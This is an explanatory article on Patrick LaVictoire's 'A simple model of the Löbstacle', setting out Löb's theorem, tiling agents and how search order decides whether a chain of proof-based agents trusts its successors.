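# "A simple model of the Löbstacle": when a proof-based agent can trust its successors

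## Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

The Löbian obstacle, or "Löbstacle", is a problem for agents that act on mathematical proof. Such an agent may have to rely on a successor, which could be a copy of itself, a modified version, or a new program it has written. If the successor reasons in the same formal theory, the agent cannot in general prove that the successor reasons correctly. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In June 2015 Patrick LaVictoire, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted "A simple model of the Löbstacle", a short piece about an endless chain of agents that must each decide whether to rely on the next. In one version the agents quit because they cannot prove that their successors are safe, while in another they prove it and continue forever.

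### Proof, truth and Löb's theorem

Every agent in the chain searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. PA has a small vocabulary (zero, "the number after", plus, times, equals and the usual logical words) and a list of axioms. Some of the axioms fix how addition and multiplication work. The rest supply induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and the number after any number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A computer can check a proof mechanically, and it can search for proofs by running through all the possible lists one after another.

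PA's sentences are about numbers. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to give every sentence and every proof a code number, which turns "there is a proof of P in PA" into a claim about numbers that PA can express. Logicians abbreviate this claim as □P. Computer programs can be coded the same way, so PA can express, and often prove, sentences about what a given program will output, even if that program searches for PA proofs. A PA-based agent needs this to reason about other agents.

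A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true sentences. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so if PA were inconsistent it would prove that 0 = 1, that every program halts, and that no program halts. Every sound theory is consistent, because contradictions are false, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, if PA is consistent, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces a theory that is still consistent but proves a falsehood.

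Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove that PA is consistent. The consistency of PA is the sentence ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of ⊥", where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Since PA does not prove this sentence, adding its denial to PA does not produce a contradiction.

Löb's theorem concerns sentences of the form □P → P, which means "if P is provable in PA, then P". Anyone who thinks that PA is sound will accept every sentence of this form. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only if it also proves P. PA therefore does not prove □P → P when P is false, or when P is true but unprovable in PA.

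Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is a contradiction, ⊥. Denying a claim is equivalent to saying that it implies a contradiction, so □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

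The proof of Löb's theorem is short, and worth having, because the agents that continue for ever depend on the same reasoning. It resembles an old paradox: "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". With "provable" in place of "true", the paradox turns into a theorem. Gödel's methods supply a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → P, "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that PA proves □P → P. Then:

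1. PA proves that L implies (□L → P), by the choice of L.
2. PA also proves some basic facts about its own proofs: that provable premises have provable consequences, and that whatever is provable is provably so. Together with line 1, these facts yield □L → □P.
3. By the supposition, □P → P. So PA proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L. So PA proves L.
5. Since PA proves L, it also proves □L, because anyone can exhibit the proof and check it. Line 3 then gives P.

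MIRI's *New report* (18 March 2015) introduced LaVictoire's primer on how Löb's theorem relates to artificial intelligence. LaVictoire's short explanation was that the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. An agent does this when it reasons about a copy of itself.

### The tiling agents argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff used the theorem to pose a problem about self-modification in their paper on tiling agents, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). A tiling agent is one that, by its own way of deciding, approves building successors that decide in much the same way, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

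Yudkowsky thought that statistical testing, which engineers usually rely on, was unsuitable for self-modifications whose risks accumulate. If each modification carries an independent one per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 37 per cent after a hundred modifications and less than one in twenty thousand after a thousand. Proofs have no such failure rate per step, provided that the axioms are true. The argument covered only particular kinds of self-modification, during some stages of development, inside the highly deterministic environment of a computer chip. Yudkowsky also conceded that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but defended it by comparison with chess, arguing that someone who cannot say how to play perfectly with infinite computing power has no hope of designing a player with limited power.

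Suppose a parent agent reasons in PA, and its one rule is to perform an action only after proving that the action is good. The parent is considering whether to switch on a successor with the same goal, theory and rule.

1. The parent needs a proof that switching on the successor is good. The result depends on what the successor goes on to do, so the parent must prove that any action the successor takes will be good.
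2. The parent has the successor's program and can reason about it. From the program it proves: if the successor takes action b, then there is a PA proof that b is good.
3. The parent wants to conclude that b is good. For that it needs the further sentence "if PA proves that b is good, then b is good".
4. This sentence has the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it only if PA already proves that b is good.

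So the parent can prove that the successor will have a proof that its action is good, but it can't conclude that the action is good. PA may well be sound, and the successor's actions may all be good, but the parent's rule requires a proof. The missing premise is "if PA proves the action is good, then it is good", and PA proves this only when it already proves that the action is good. Adding such premises as axioms doesn't help, because a theory that contained "if this theory proves P, then P" for every P would, by Löb's theorem, prove every P, including contradictions.

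A parent that required only consistency of its successor would fare no better. Sevilla Molina (2016), in *Löbstacle*, imagines an AI, D1, that wants to add axioms to its knowledge base so that it can prove more. The enlarged reasoner is D2. Before making the change, D1 has to prove that D2 is consistent, since an inconsistent D2 would prove every statement. But D2 proves everything that D1 proves, so if D2 is consistent, D1 is too, and D1 can prove this conditional. A proof in D1 that D2 is consistent would therefore give D1 a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out unless D1 is already inconsistent. Sevilla Molina concludes that such an AI would build only successors strictly weaker than itself, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

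D1 required only that D2 be consistent. That would not have made D2 safe to rely on, because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods, as PA does when "PA is inconsistent" is added to its axioms. The parent in the tiling argument needs the stronger assurance that its successor's conclusions are true, which is what "trust" means in the literature on the obstacle. The problem can also arise with only one machine, because an agent that keeps running is in effect its own successor. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a later critique, says the problem arises for any agent that reasons about its own future behaviour.

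### Why the parent cannot check every choice

Step 4 of the argument leaves a gap. Löb's theorem does not prevent the parent from proving that b is good without relying on the successor's proofs. Why not have the parent check in advance everything the successor might do?

This works for a simple enough successor, but the parent wants a successor that reasons better than it does, perhaps with more memory and faster processors. If the parent could work out beforehand what the successor would do in every situation, there would be little point in building it. The parent must instead reason about the successor's reliability without being able to predict its particular choices, which researchers call Vingean reflection, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein,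 includes the problem alongside decision theory and logical uncertainty.

In the discussion under Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012), a participant argued that a parent who reasons case by case must consider every combination of the successor's sensor readings, its actions and the states of the world. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the successor's size, so that size can in general be only about the logarithm of the number of cases the parent can check. For example, a parent that can check a million cases can handle about twenty yes-or-no facts, which have 1,048,576 combinations. As a remedy, the participant proposed the "Vingean Principle", which says that the parent should reason only about "all actions that the successor takes" and never about a list of them. But step 3 required a general claim of that kind, which was not available.

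Participants disagreed about how far this goes. Another participant described programs that can accept any successor provably equivalent to themselves, even when the first program lacks the time to compute what later ones will do. The objection was that these programs give self-replacement a special status. Such an agent would approve rewriting itself into a copy, but would have no grounds for approving the same copy if it had to build it out of transistors.

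### The post and its background

LaVictoire's post appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical discussion of problems like these. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced the public launch on 18 March 2015, after several months of private use. *Welcome!*, MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein's greeting to the forum's first, invited members, put the Löbian obstacle first among the topics for discussion. When the forum opened to more contributors, LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) described the aim informally: an agent that modifies itself to become better at inference should be able to trust that the modified version will be better at achieving its goals. The AI Alignment Forum superseded the site in 2018.

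GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the discussion site LessWrong, dates "A simple model of the Löbstacle" to 11 June 2015 and gives the author as "orthonormal". The same username is on the forum's welcome to new contributors and on the post that presented the primer on Löb's theorem, both of which MIRI credits to LaVictoire. At the end of the post on the Löbstacle, LaVictoire thanks "Benja" for working out the material together, so Fallenstein contributed to the result but did not write the post.

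Fallenstein had already explored the problem through a game in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. Professor Quirrell, a character from the Harry Potter books, gives the player a score of one and shows the player a computer program. The player may take the winnings, self-destruct and lose everything, or double down, which doubles the score and starts another round. In the new round, the program just shown chooses the player's move, and Quirrell, who wants the player to self-destruct, picks another program to show it. Doubling down is therefore safe only if the program shown will not self-destruct and will double down only on programs that are safe in the same sense. Fallenstein first considered a series of players, AI(0), AI(1) and so on. AI(0) reasons in PA, and each later player reasons in the previous player's theory plus the principle that whatever that theory proves is true. AI(7)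 will double down on AI(6), but Löb's theorem prevents it from doubling down on AI(7). Even if Quirrell offers the players in descending order, the doubling stops at AI(0), which has no weaker theory to rely on. Fallenstein then proposed a player whose theory leaves its level in the series unspecified, and sketched a proof that this player would double down on itself. Fallenstein later acknowledged a problem with the proof and posted a new one, dated 22 August 2012 and described as "hopefully correct". The game deliberately left out any comparison of expected values before and after a rewrite. LaVictoire's model has a similar choice between quitting, exploding and continuing, but it assigns a number to each outcome and gives every agent in the chain the same theory.

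## The model's rules, and the agents that quit

LaVictoire numbers the agents A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, and places each in a universe of its own, U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on. A universe in this model is a short program that takes an action and returns a payoff. There are three actions:

- Uₙ(Quit) = 0
- Uₙ(Explode) = −10
- Uₙ(Continue) = 2⁻ⁿ + Uₙ₊₁(Aₙ₊₁)

In the last line, Aₙ₊₁ stands for whatever action the next agent chooses. Quitting ends the chain with nothing, and exploding ends it with a loss of 10. Continuing earns a reward, which is 1 for A₀, 1/2 for A₁, 1/4 for A₂, and keeps halving after that. It also adds the next agent's payoff in the next universe, so an agent that continues has a stake in everything that happens further down the chain. For A₀ the possibilities begin like this:

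| What the agents do | Payoff to A₀ |
|---|---|
| A₀ quits | 0 |
| A₀ continues, A₁ quits | 1 |
| A₀ and A₁ continue, A₂ quits | 1.5 |
| A₀ continues, A₁ explodes | −9 |
| A₀ and A₁ continue, A₂ explodes | −8.5 |
| Every agent continues | 2 |

The rewards never add up to more than 2, so an explosion anywhere down the chain leaves A₀ with less than −8. A₀ should therefore quit if an explosion is coming and continue otherwise. Since no agent gains anything by exploding, a sensible chain of agents would continue forever.

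To get the payoff of 2 in the last row, we must read Uₙ as the sum of the rewards that the agents actually collect, plus the final 0 or −10 if the chain stops. We can't get it by running U₀(Continue) as an ordinary program, because U₀ calls U₁, which calls U₂, and if no agent ever stops, the calls never return an answer. The equations don't determine the payoff either, because they require only that each universe's payoff exceed the next one's by the right reward. The payoffs 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on meet this requirement, but so do the same numbers with 5 added to each (7, 6, 5.5, 5.25 and so on). If everyone continues from Aₙ onwards, the sum of the rewards is 2⁻ⁿ + 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ + 2⁻ⁿ⁻² + …, which equals 2¹⁻ⁿ. PA can express claims about such sums, even though its vocabulary covers only whole numbers, because a fraction can be written as a pair of whole numbers and an infinite sum can be described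 by how its running totals behave.

### How an agent chooses

Each agent has a finite list of payoffs to aim for, which may differ from one agent to the next. The agent pairs every payoff on its list with every action and goes through the pairs from the highest payoff to the lowest. For each pair (a, u), it checks whether PA proves that Uₙ(a) ≥ u, meaning that action a yields at least u. It takes the first action for which the check succeeds, or a default action if every check fails.

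Several pairs share the same payoff because each number on the list is paired with three actions. LaVictoire's rule doesn't specify how to order tied pairs, so whoever sets up the agents has to choose the order.

No real computer could run these agents. A program that searches for a PA proof will find one if it exists, but otherwise it will search forever, so an agent built that way would get stuck the first time there was no proof to find. The model therefore gives each agent an ideal test of provability, which always returns yes or no. This means a shortage of time or memory can't explain the agents' failure.

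The design comes from modal UDT, a form of "updateless decision theory" in which an agent chooses by looking for proofs about what its actions would lead to. LaVictoire was already borrowing from modal UDT in 2015, and cousin_it (Vladimir Slepnev) explained the idea with sentences of arithmetic in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017). A sentence describing an outcome can depend logically on a sentence describing an action, even though it makes little sense to say that 1 + 1 = 2 causes 2 + 2 = 4. An agent that can prove how the action and outcome sentences are connected can choose its action accordingly.

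The agent starts with the highest payoff because, if it searched in an arbitrary order and stopped at the first thing it could prove, it might accept a guarantee of −10 when a guarantee of 0 was available. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* justifies the descending order on the grounds that the agent gets an outcome at least as good as the best it can prove it will get.

LaVictoire also wanted the search order to be known. In the earlier work on Vingean reflection, one part of the agent suggests actions and another part verifies them, and the verifier can't predict the suggestions. In this model, every agent's list is part of its program, so PA can prove which check Aₙ₊₁ makes first. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* uses the same feature to give an algorithm that predicts what agents of this kind will do, provided their search order is simple.

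### Why the agents quit

LaVictoire's first claim is that the agents can still fail to trust each other. Suppose Aₙ₊₁ first checks (Explode, u) for some u greater than −10, and Aₙ's own list includes at least one payoff greater than −9 and at most 0. Then Aₙ will quit, even though Aₙ₊₁ will not explode.

Aₙ₊₁ begins by checking whether exploding is a good idea, but this check is harmless, at least in practice. Exploding yields −10 and PA can prove this, so if PA is consistent, it will not prove that exploding yields more. The check then fails, and Aₙ₊₁ moves on to the next pair. It will never explode as long as it finds something better further down its list, such as a proof that quitting yields at least 0.

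The trouble is what Aₙ can prove about this.

1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including the false sentence that exploding yields at least u. Aₙ₊₁ would pass its first check and explode. PA can follow this reasoning, so PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, then Aₙ₊₁ explodes".
2. If Aₙ₊₁ explodes, then Uₙ(Continue) is 2⁻ⁿ − 10. This is −9 for A₀ and even lower for later agents.
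3. Suppose that PA proved that continuing yields Aₙ more than −9. By step 2, PA would then also prove that Aₙ₊₁ does not explode. By step 1, it would prove that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent PA does not prove this. So PA does not prove that continuing yields more than −9.

Every check on Continue fails for payoffs above −9, by step 4, and every check on Explode fails for payoffs above −10. The checks on Quit fail for payoffs above 0, because quitting yields exactly 0. The first check to succeed therefore pairs Quit with the highest payoff on Aₙ's list that is not above 0, so Aₙ quits.

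The condition on Aₙ's list rules out a case in which the agent's choice would depend on how it broke a tie. If A₀ had only the payoffs 1 and −9.5 to aim for, it could prove that continuing yields at least −9.5, since even the worst possible chain gives it −9. It could prove the same about quitting.

The proof does not involve Aₙ₊₂ or any later agent. The model's chain of agents is endless, but the failure requires only two, one of which has to rely on the other.

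### An example

Let each agent Aₙ have two payoffs on its list, 2⁻ⁿ and 0, and let it break ties by trying Explode first, then Continue, then Quit. A₀'s payoffs are then 1 and 0, and it makes six checks:

| Check | Sentence that A₀ needs PA to prove | True? | Provable in PA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploding yields at least 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Continuing yields at least 1 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Quitting yields at least 1 | No | No |
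| 4 | Exploding yields at least 0 | No | No |
| 5 | Continuing yields at least 0 | Yes | No |
| 6 | Quitting yields at least 0 | Yes | Yes |

A₀ quits at the sixth check and gets 0. If it had continued, it would have received 1, because A₁ is in the same position with respect to A₂ and would also have quit. If no agent in the chain had quit, A₀ would have received 2.

A₀ goes wrong at the second and fifth checks. Both sentences are true because A₁ doesn't explode. A₁ has the same theory and the same kind of list as A₀, and it isn't malicious or badly built. It would explode only if PA were inconsistent, and A₀ can't prove that PA is consistent.

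An agent that assigned a probability p to PA being inconsistent would expect an average of 1 − 10p from continuing, since it would get −9 if PA is inconsistent and 1 if PA is consistent. Quitting would be better only if p were greater than one in ten, and hardly any mathematician doubts PA that much. But A₀ doesn't use probabilities, so when it can't prove that continuing is safe, it treats continuing as if it were certain to end in an explosion.

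### Payoffs and conditionals

The example depends on what the agents try to prove. A₀ tries to prove statements about U₀(Continue), the number that the universe returns when it receives the action "Continue". This number is the same whatever A₀ does. Agents in modal UDT instead look for proofs of conditionals, such as "if A₀ continues, then A₀ gets at least 1". In ordinary logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so an agent that is not going to continue might be able to prove that continuing leads to an excellent outcome. Decision theorists call such conditionals spurious counterfactuals.

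If the agents in the example searched for proofs of conditionals, they wouldn't quit. One such conditional is "if A₀ continues, then A₀ gets at least 1". If PA is inconsistent, A₀ passes its own first check and explodes. It doesn't continue, so the conditional is trivially true. If PA is consistent, it can prove "if A₀ explodes, then A₀ gets at least 1" only by proving that A₀ doesn't explode, and A₀ would respond to such a proof by exploding. So there is no such proof, and A₀ doesn't explode. The same argument applies to every other agent. Since no agent explodes, an agent that continues from A₀'s position gets at least 1, and the conditional is true again. PA can prove both cases, so A₀ would find a proof of the conditional at its second check and continue.

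LaVictoire's program uses payoffs, but the short proof of the first claim switches at one point to a conditional. The claim holds for the program as written but not, in general, for the conditional version, as the example shows.

A trick that decision theorists already knew saves the agents in the conditional version. An agent "plays chicken with the universe" if it takes an action whenever it can prove that it won't take it. If the theory is consistent, this guarantees that no such proof exists, so the agent never reasons about an action it has already ruled out. Benson-Tilsen showed that for simple agents with a known search order, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour. An agent that searches for conditionals and tries Explode first is playing chicken with respect to exploding, even if nobody designed it to.

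### What A₀ is missing

With payoffs rather than conditionals, the only premise A₀ lacks is that PA is consistent. Suppose A₀ searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", and the other agents stay the same. This stronger theory proves that A₁ fails its first check. It also proves that A₁ can't show that continuing is safe, since PA can prove Gödel's second theorem about itself. It follows that A₁ quits and that continuing yields exactly 1. A₀ would find this proof at its second check and collect the reward.

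This fits a more general result about modal UDT. According to *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, a modal UDT agent does at least as well as any rival on a fair decision problem if the agent's theory can prove what the rival would do and get. A problem is fair, roughly, if the payoff depends only on the action and not on how the agent chose it. According to a comment on the result, a strong enough consistency axiom always suffices.

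Giving every agent the stronger theory would not help. A₁ would then explode if that theory were inconsistent, so A₀ would need to prove in the same theory that it is consistent. Gödel's theorem again rules this out. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains, the theorem covers every consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list, so no single shared theory will get these agents past their second check. They face this problem only because they try Explode before Continue when the two are tied.

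## The agents that continue for ever, and how search order decides

LaVictoire's second claim in *A simple model of the Löbstacle* is that every agent continues if PA proves that each agent Aₙ begins by checking the pair (Continue, u) for some payoff u below 2¹⁻ⁿ.

Aₙ gets the limit, 2¹⁻ⁿ, if no agent ever stops. As an example, suppose the only payoff on each agent's list is u = 1.5 × 2⁻ⁿ, and an agent quits by default if all its checks fail. A₀ then checks whether continuing yields at least 1.5, A₁ whether it yields at least 0.75, and so on. A₀ can get 1.5 only if A₁ continues too, since A₀'s own reward is 1.

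The rules seem at first to allow two outcomes: these agents all continue, or they all quit. If they all continue, each gets more than the payoff it checks for, so the sentences they check are true and may well be provable. If they all quit, continuing would yield only 2⁻ⁿ, so the sentences would be false. A sound theory would not prove them, and every agent would fail its check and quit.

### The proof

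Löb's theorem rules out the second outcome. Let P be the sentence "every agent continues".

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. If every agent continues, then continuing yields Aₙ the sum of all the rewards from its own onwards, which is 2¹⁻ⁿ. PA can do this calculation, so it proves that continuing yields Aₙ at least 1.5 × 2⁻ⁿ, for each n.
3. This is the first sentence that Aₙ checks. The check succeeds, so Aₙ continues. The same goes for every other agent, so P is true.
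4. Steps 1 to 3 use only arithmetic and the agents' programs, so PA can follow them. PA therefore proves □P → P, "if P is provable, then P".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

Since PA is sound, every agent really does continue, and A₀ gets 2.

Step 4 requires PA to prove how all the agents begin in a single proof. It would not be enough for them all to begin this way, or for PA to prove it separately for A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, because each of those proofs would cover only one agent and P is a claim about the whole chain.

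The proof ignores everything that comes after the first check. If the agents exploded by default instead of quitting, they would still all continue.

### Why this does not contradict Gödel

The agents in the previous section quit because a proof that their successors were safe would also have proved that PA is consistent. PA can prove P without proving its own consistency, because every agent would pass its first check and continue whether or not PA is consistent.

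A₀ can predict what its successors will do in this problem, but it still can't prove in general that whatever they prove is true. PA proves "if P is provable, then P" for this particular P because it proves P itself.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), whose coauthors include LaVictoire and Fallenstein, had already used the same kind of argument for two players. Each player is a program that can read the other's code and must cooperate or defect. A program called FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also seems to fit the rules. If PA proves that both cooperate, each finds the proof it is looking for, so both do cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that they cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev was the first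 to show this. According to Barasz and colleagues, the FairBots cooperate rather than defect because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. LaVictoire's agents likewise need a proof to continue.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use theories that contradict each other, such as PA plus "PA is consistent" and PA plus "PA is inconsistent". It is enough that both theories prove whatever PA proves, and that PA can prove this. The same is true of the chain, because if PA proves P, so does any theory that includes PA. An agent using such a theory would pass its first check. An agent that believed a falsehood about PA would therefore also continue, which is another sign that the proof doesn't depend on the successors reasoning well.

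Programs of this kind can work without an ideal test of provability. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot that looks only at proofs up to a certain length will still cooperate with itself if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised proof-based games between programs in the proof-checking language Lean 4, with an automated system that writes the cooperation proofs. In an endless chain, no single length limit would be enough for every agent, because the number n takes more and more symbols to write.

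### Trying Quit first

LaVictoire also gives a weaker variant, in which an agent checks (Quit, u) first and (Continue, u) second. The payoff u must be greater than 0, or the first check would succeed and the agent would quit. LaVictoire writes that "the analogous proof goes through", but P has to change. If PA were inconsistent, the first check would succeed and these agents would quit. "Every agent continues" therefore implies that PA is consistent, so PA can't prove that every agent continues.

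A weaker sentence N, "no agent explodes", works. Suppose PA proves N. Then PA proves that continuing yields Aₙ at least 2⁻ⁿ, because Aₙ gets its own reward and the later agents can't bring the total below that. If u is at most 2⁻ⁿ, the agent's second check will succeed, so it will continue unless it has already quit. Either way it doesn't explode. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves □N → N, and by Löb's theorem it proves N.

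The agents then continue in practice. Their first check fails, because quitting yields 0 and PA doesn't prove otherwise, and their second check succeeds. A₀ gets 2, although it can prove only that it will get at least 1. To prove more, it would have to prove that A₁ doesn't quit, which would amount to proving that PA is consistent.

The argument supports a limit of 2⁻ⁿ for Aₙ, but the post gives this limit for Aₙ₊₁, whose reward is half as large. The post's limit would allow A₁ to use u = 0.75. But if PA were inconsistent, A₂ would quit and A₁ would get only 0.5 from continuing. PA can't rule this out, so A₁ can't prove that continuing yields at least 0.75. The index is probably a slip, since the post's explanation is about what Aₙ would receive.

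### Trying Explode second

The post's definitions give a counterexample to the broader claim it ends with. The claim is that self-trust will fail if an agent has to consider any Explode action before "a correct counterfactual about `Continue'", meaning a true statement about what continuing would yield.

Let each agent's payoffs be 2⁻ⁿ and 0, as in the example where the agents quit, but let the agents break ties by trying Quit first, then Explode, then Continue.

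1. If PA is inconsistent, it proves that quitting yields at least 2⁻ⁿ. Aₙ passes its first check and quits, so it never gets as far as considering Explode.
2. If PA is consistent, no check on Explode succeeds, because PA proves that exploding yields −10 and both payoffs on the list are higher. The agent won't reach its default action either, because PA proves that quitting yields at least 0. So Aₙ doesn't explode.
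3. PA can follow both of these arguments, and it proves that one of the two cases must hold. It therefore proves that no agent explodes, without having to prove which case is the real one.
4. It follows that continuing yields Aₙ at least 2⁻ⁿ, and PA proves this too.

A₀ therefore stops at its third check:

| Check | Sentence that A₀ needs PA to prove | True? | Provable in PA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quitting yields at least 1 | No | No |
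| 2 | Exploding yields at least 1 | No | No |
| 3 | Continuing yields at least 1 | Yes | Yes |

All the later agents do the same, so nobody ever stops and A₀ gets 2.

A₀ can't prove that A₁ will fail its second check. Barasz and colleagues note that, similarly, in their setting PA can't prove that a false statement about what a program will do has no proof, although PA plus "PA is consistent" can. But A₀ needs to prove only that A₁ won't explode, and in the one case where the check on Explode would succeed, A₁ would already have quit.

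With these two payoffs there are six ways of breaking ties, and the action that the agents try first settles the result:

| Tried first | What agents would do if PA were inconsistent | Can PA prove that no agent explodes? | What agents actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explode | Explode | No | Quit |
| Quit | Quit | Yes | Continue |
| Continue | Continue | Yes | Continue |

If PA were inconsistent, it would prove whichever sentence came first, so the first pair would determine what the agents do. If PA is consistent, the agents won't explode under any order. The post's closing claim is wrong for only one of the six orders, the one in the counterexample.

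The rest of the list can still matter when the payoffs are different. Suppose the payoffs are 1.5 × 2⁻ⁿ and 0, and the agents try Quit first. They can prove that nobody explodes, so continuing yields at least 2⁻ⁿ, but their list has nothing between that and 0. They can't prove that continuing yields 1.5 × 2⁻ⁿ, so they move on to 0, try Quit first, and quit. They quit because their list is too coarse for them to notice that continuing is better, not because they trust their successors too little.

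Benson-Tilsen found that search order has a similarly limited effect on agents that look for proofs of conditionals, going through the possible outcomes of each action separately. Such an agent assigns each action either its true outcome or the first outcome it tried for that action, so reordering the outcomes after the first doesn't change what it does.

### When the agents need Löb's theorem

In the counterexample, PA can prove by considering both cases that nobody explodes, without using Löb's theorem. The same is true if the agents try Continue first and their payoffs are 2⁻ⁿ and 0, so LaVictoire's second claim doesn't require Löb's theorem there either.

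Agents that aim for more than 2⁻ⁿ may need Löb's theorem to get around an infinite regress. In the original example, the only payoff is 1.5 × 2⁻ⁿ. Knowing that nobody will explode guarantees Aₙ only 2⁻ⁿ, so it can't pass its check unless it can also prove that Aₙ₊₁ will continue. Aₙ₊₁ must in turn prove that Aₙ₊₂ will continue, and so on.

Even then, the theorem is unnecessary if 0 is on the list and the agents always try Continue first. PA can prove that nobody explodes, so it can prove that each agent would continue when it reached 0, if not before. It follows that they all continue and each gets 2¹⁻ⁿ, so the check for 1.5 × 2⁻ⁿ succeeds after all.

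### Changing the theory between checks

Agents that try Explode first can continue if they change theories between checks, but giving the whole chain one stronger theory doesn't help. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes an "escalating" version of modal UDT, which switches to a stronger theory every time a check fails. Each new theory includes the axiom that the previous one is consistent, so the agent can prove that its earlier checks failed.

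Suppose every agent tries Explode first, using PA, and then Continue, using PA+1, which is PA plus "PA is consistent". If PA+1 proves that every agent continues, then each agent's second check succeeds. PA+1 also proves that the first check fails, since PA refutes the sentence being checked and PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent. So PA+1 proves that if PA+1 proves "every agent continues", then every agent continues. Löb's theorem applies to PA+1 as well, so PA+1 proves that every agent continues.

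Barasz and colleagues used a similar device in PrudentBot, a program that cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If PrudentBot used PA for both proofs, it would not cooperate with itself.

Escalation has limits. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives a problem in which a theory can't predict what the agent will do, even if the theory has more consistency axioms than the agent has checks. In another problem, the payoff depends on such a prediction, and an agent that always takes the same action does better than the escalating one. LaVictoire's chain has no such predictor, because each universe runs the next agent.

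### How robust the proofs are

LaVictoire concluded that "Löbian cycles" like the one in the second claim don't seem to be a robust foundation for Vingean reflection. The counterexample weakens the reason given for this conclusion, since agents can consider exploding before continuing and still trust each other. But it does little to weaken the conclusion itself, because moving Explode from second place to first still reduces A₀'s payoff from 2 to 0, even though the check on Explode fails in both cases.

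A single agent with a bad search order can make every agent before it quit. Suppose every agent has the payoffs 2⁻ⁿ and 0 and tries Continue first, except for A₅, which tries Explode first. If PA were inconsistent, A₀ to A₄ would all continue and A₅ would explode. None of the first five agents can rule this out, so they all quit and A₀ gets nothing. But if the other agents try Quit first, only A₄ quits. A₃ can prove that continuing is safe, because A₄ would quit if PA were inconsistent. The agents before A₃ can prove the same about their own successors, so A₀ gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875. LaVictoire's weaker variant is more robust in this respect.

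All these results also require each agent to know what its successors will check first. A parent that builds a more capable successor may not know this, and Benson-Tilsen shows that this knowledge can be harmful for agents that rely on conditionals. If PA proves that an agent choosing between $5 and $10 takes the $5, then PA also proves that it doesn't take the $10, and therefore proves the spurious counterfactual "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing". If the agent looks for a proof of this conditional before the true one, it will take the $5. So if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent does take it. When this argument can be carried out in PA, which requires knowing the search order, Löb's theorem implies that the agent takes the $5.

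## Four proposals for restoring trust, and an objection

A parent that doesn't know what its successor will check needs a general reason to rely on the successor's proofs. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) worked out what that reason would have to be for one kind of agent. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. The suggester, a component the agent doesn't fully trust, can propose another action, but only with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, takes the proposed action.

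For such an agent, rewriting itself is an action like any other. If the suggester proposes a successor with the same design, the parent must prove that the successor's default is good enough. The parent also needs the premise missing from the tiling argument, that whatever the successor proves is true.

### Successors with weaker theories

The parent can have this premise as an axiom if its theory is stronger than the successor's. Fallenstein and Soares start with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and call it T₀. Each later theory (T₁, T₂ and so on) adds axioms that whatever the previous theory proves is true. A parent that uses T₇ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₆. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because no theory in the series has such axioms about its own proofs. But the agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀, just as the doubling stops at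 AI(0) in Fallenstein's game with Professor Quirrell. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would allow more rewrites, but they would still run out, and the first agent would have to assume more.

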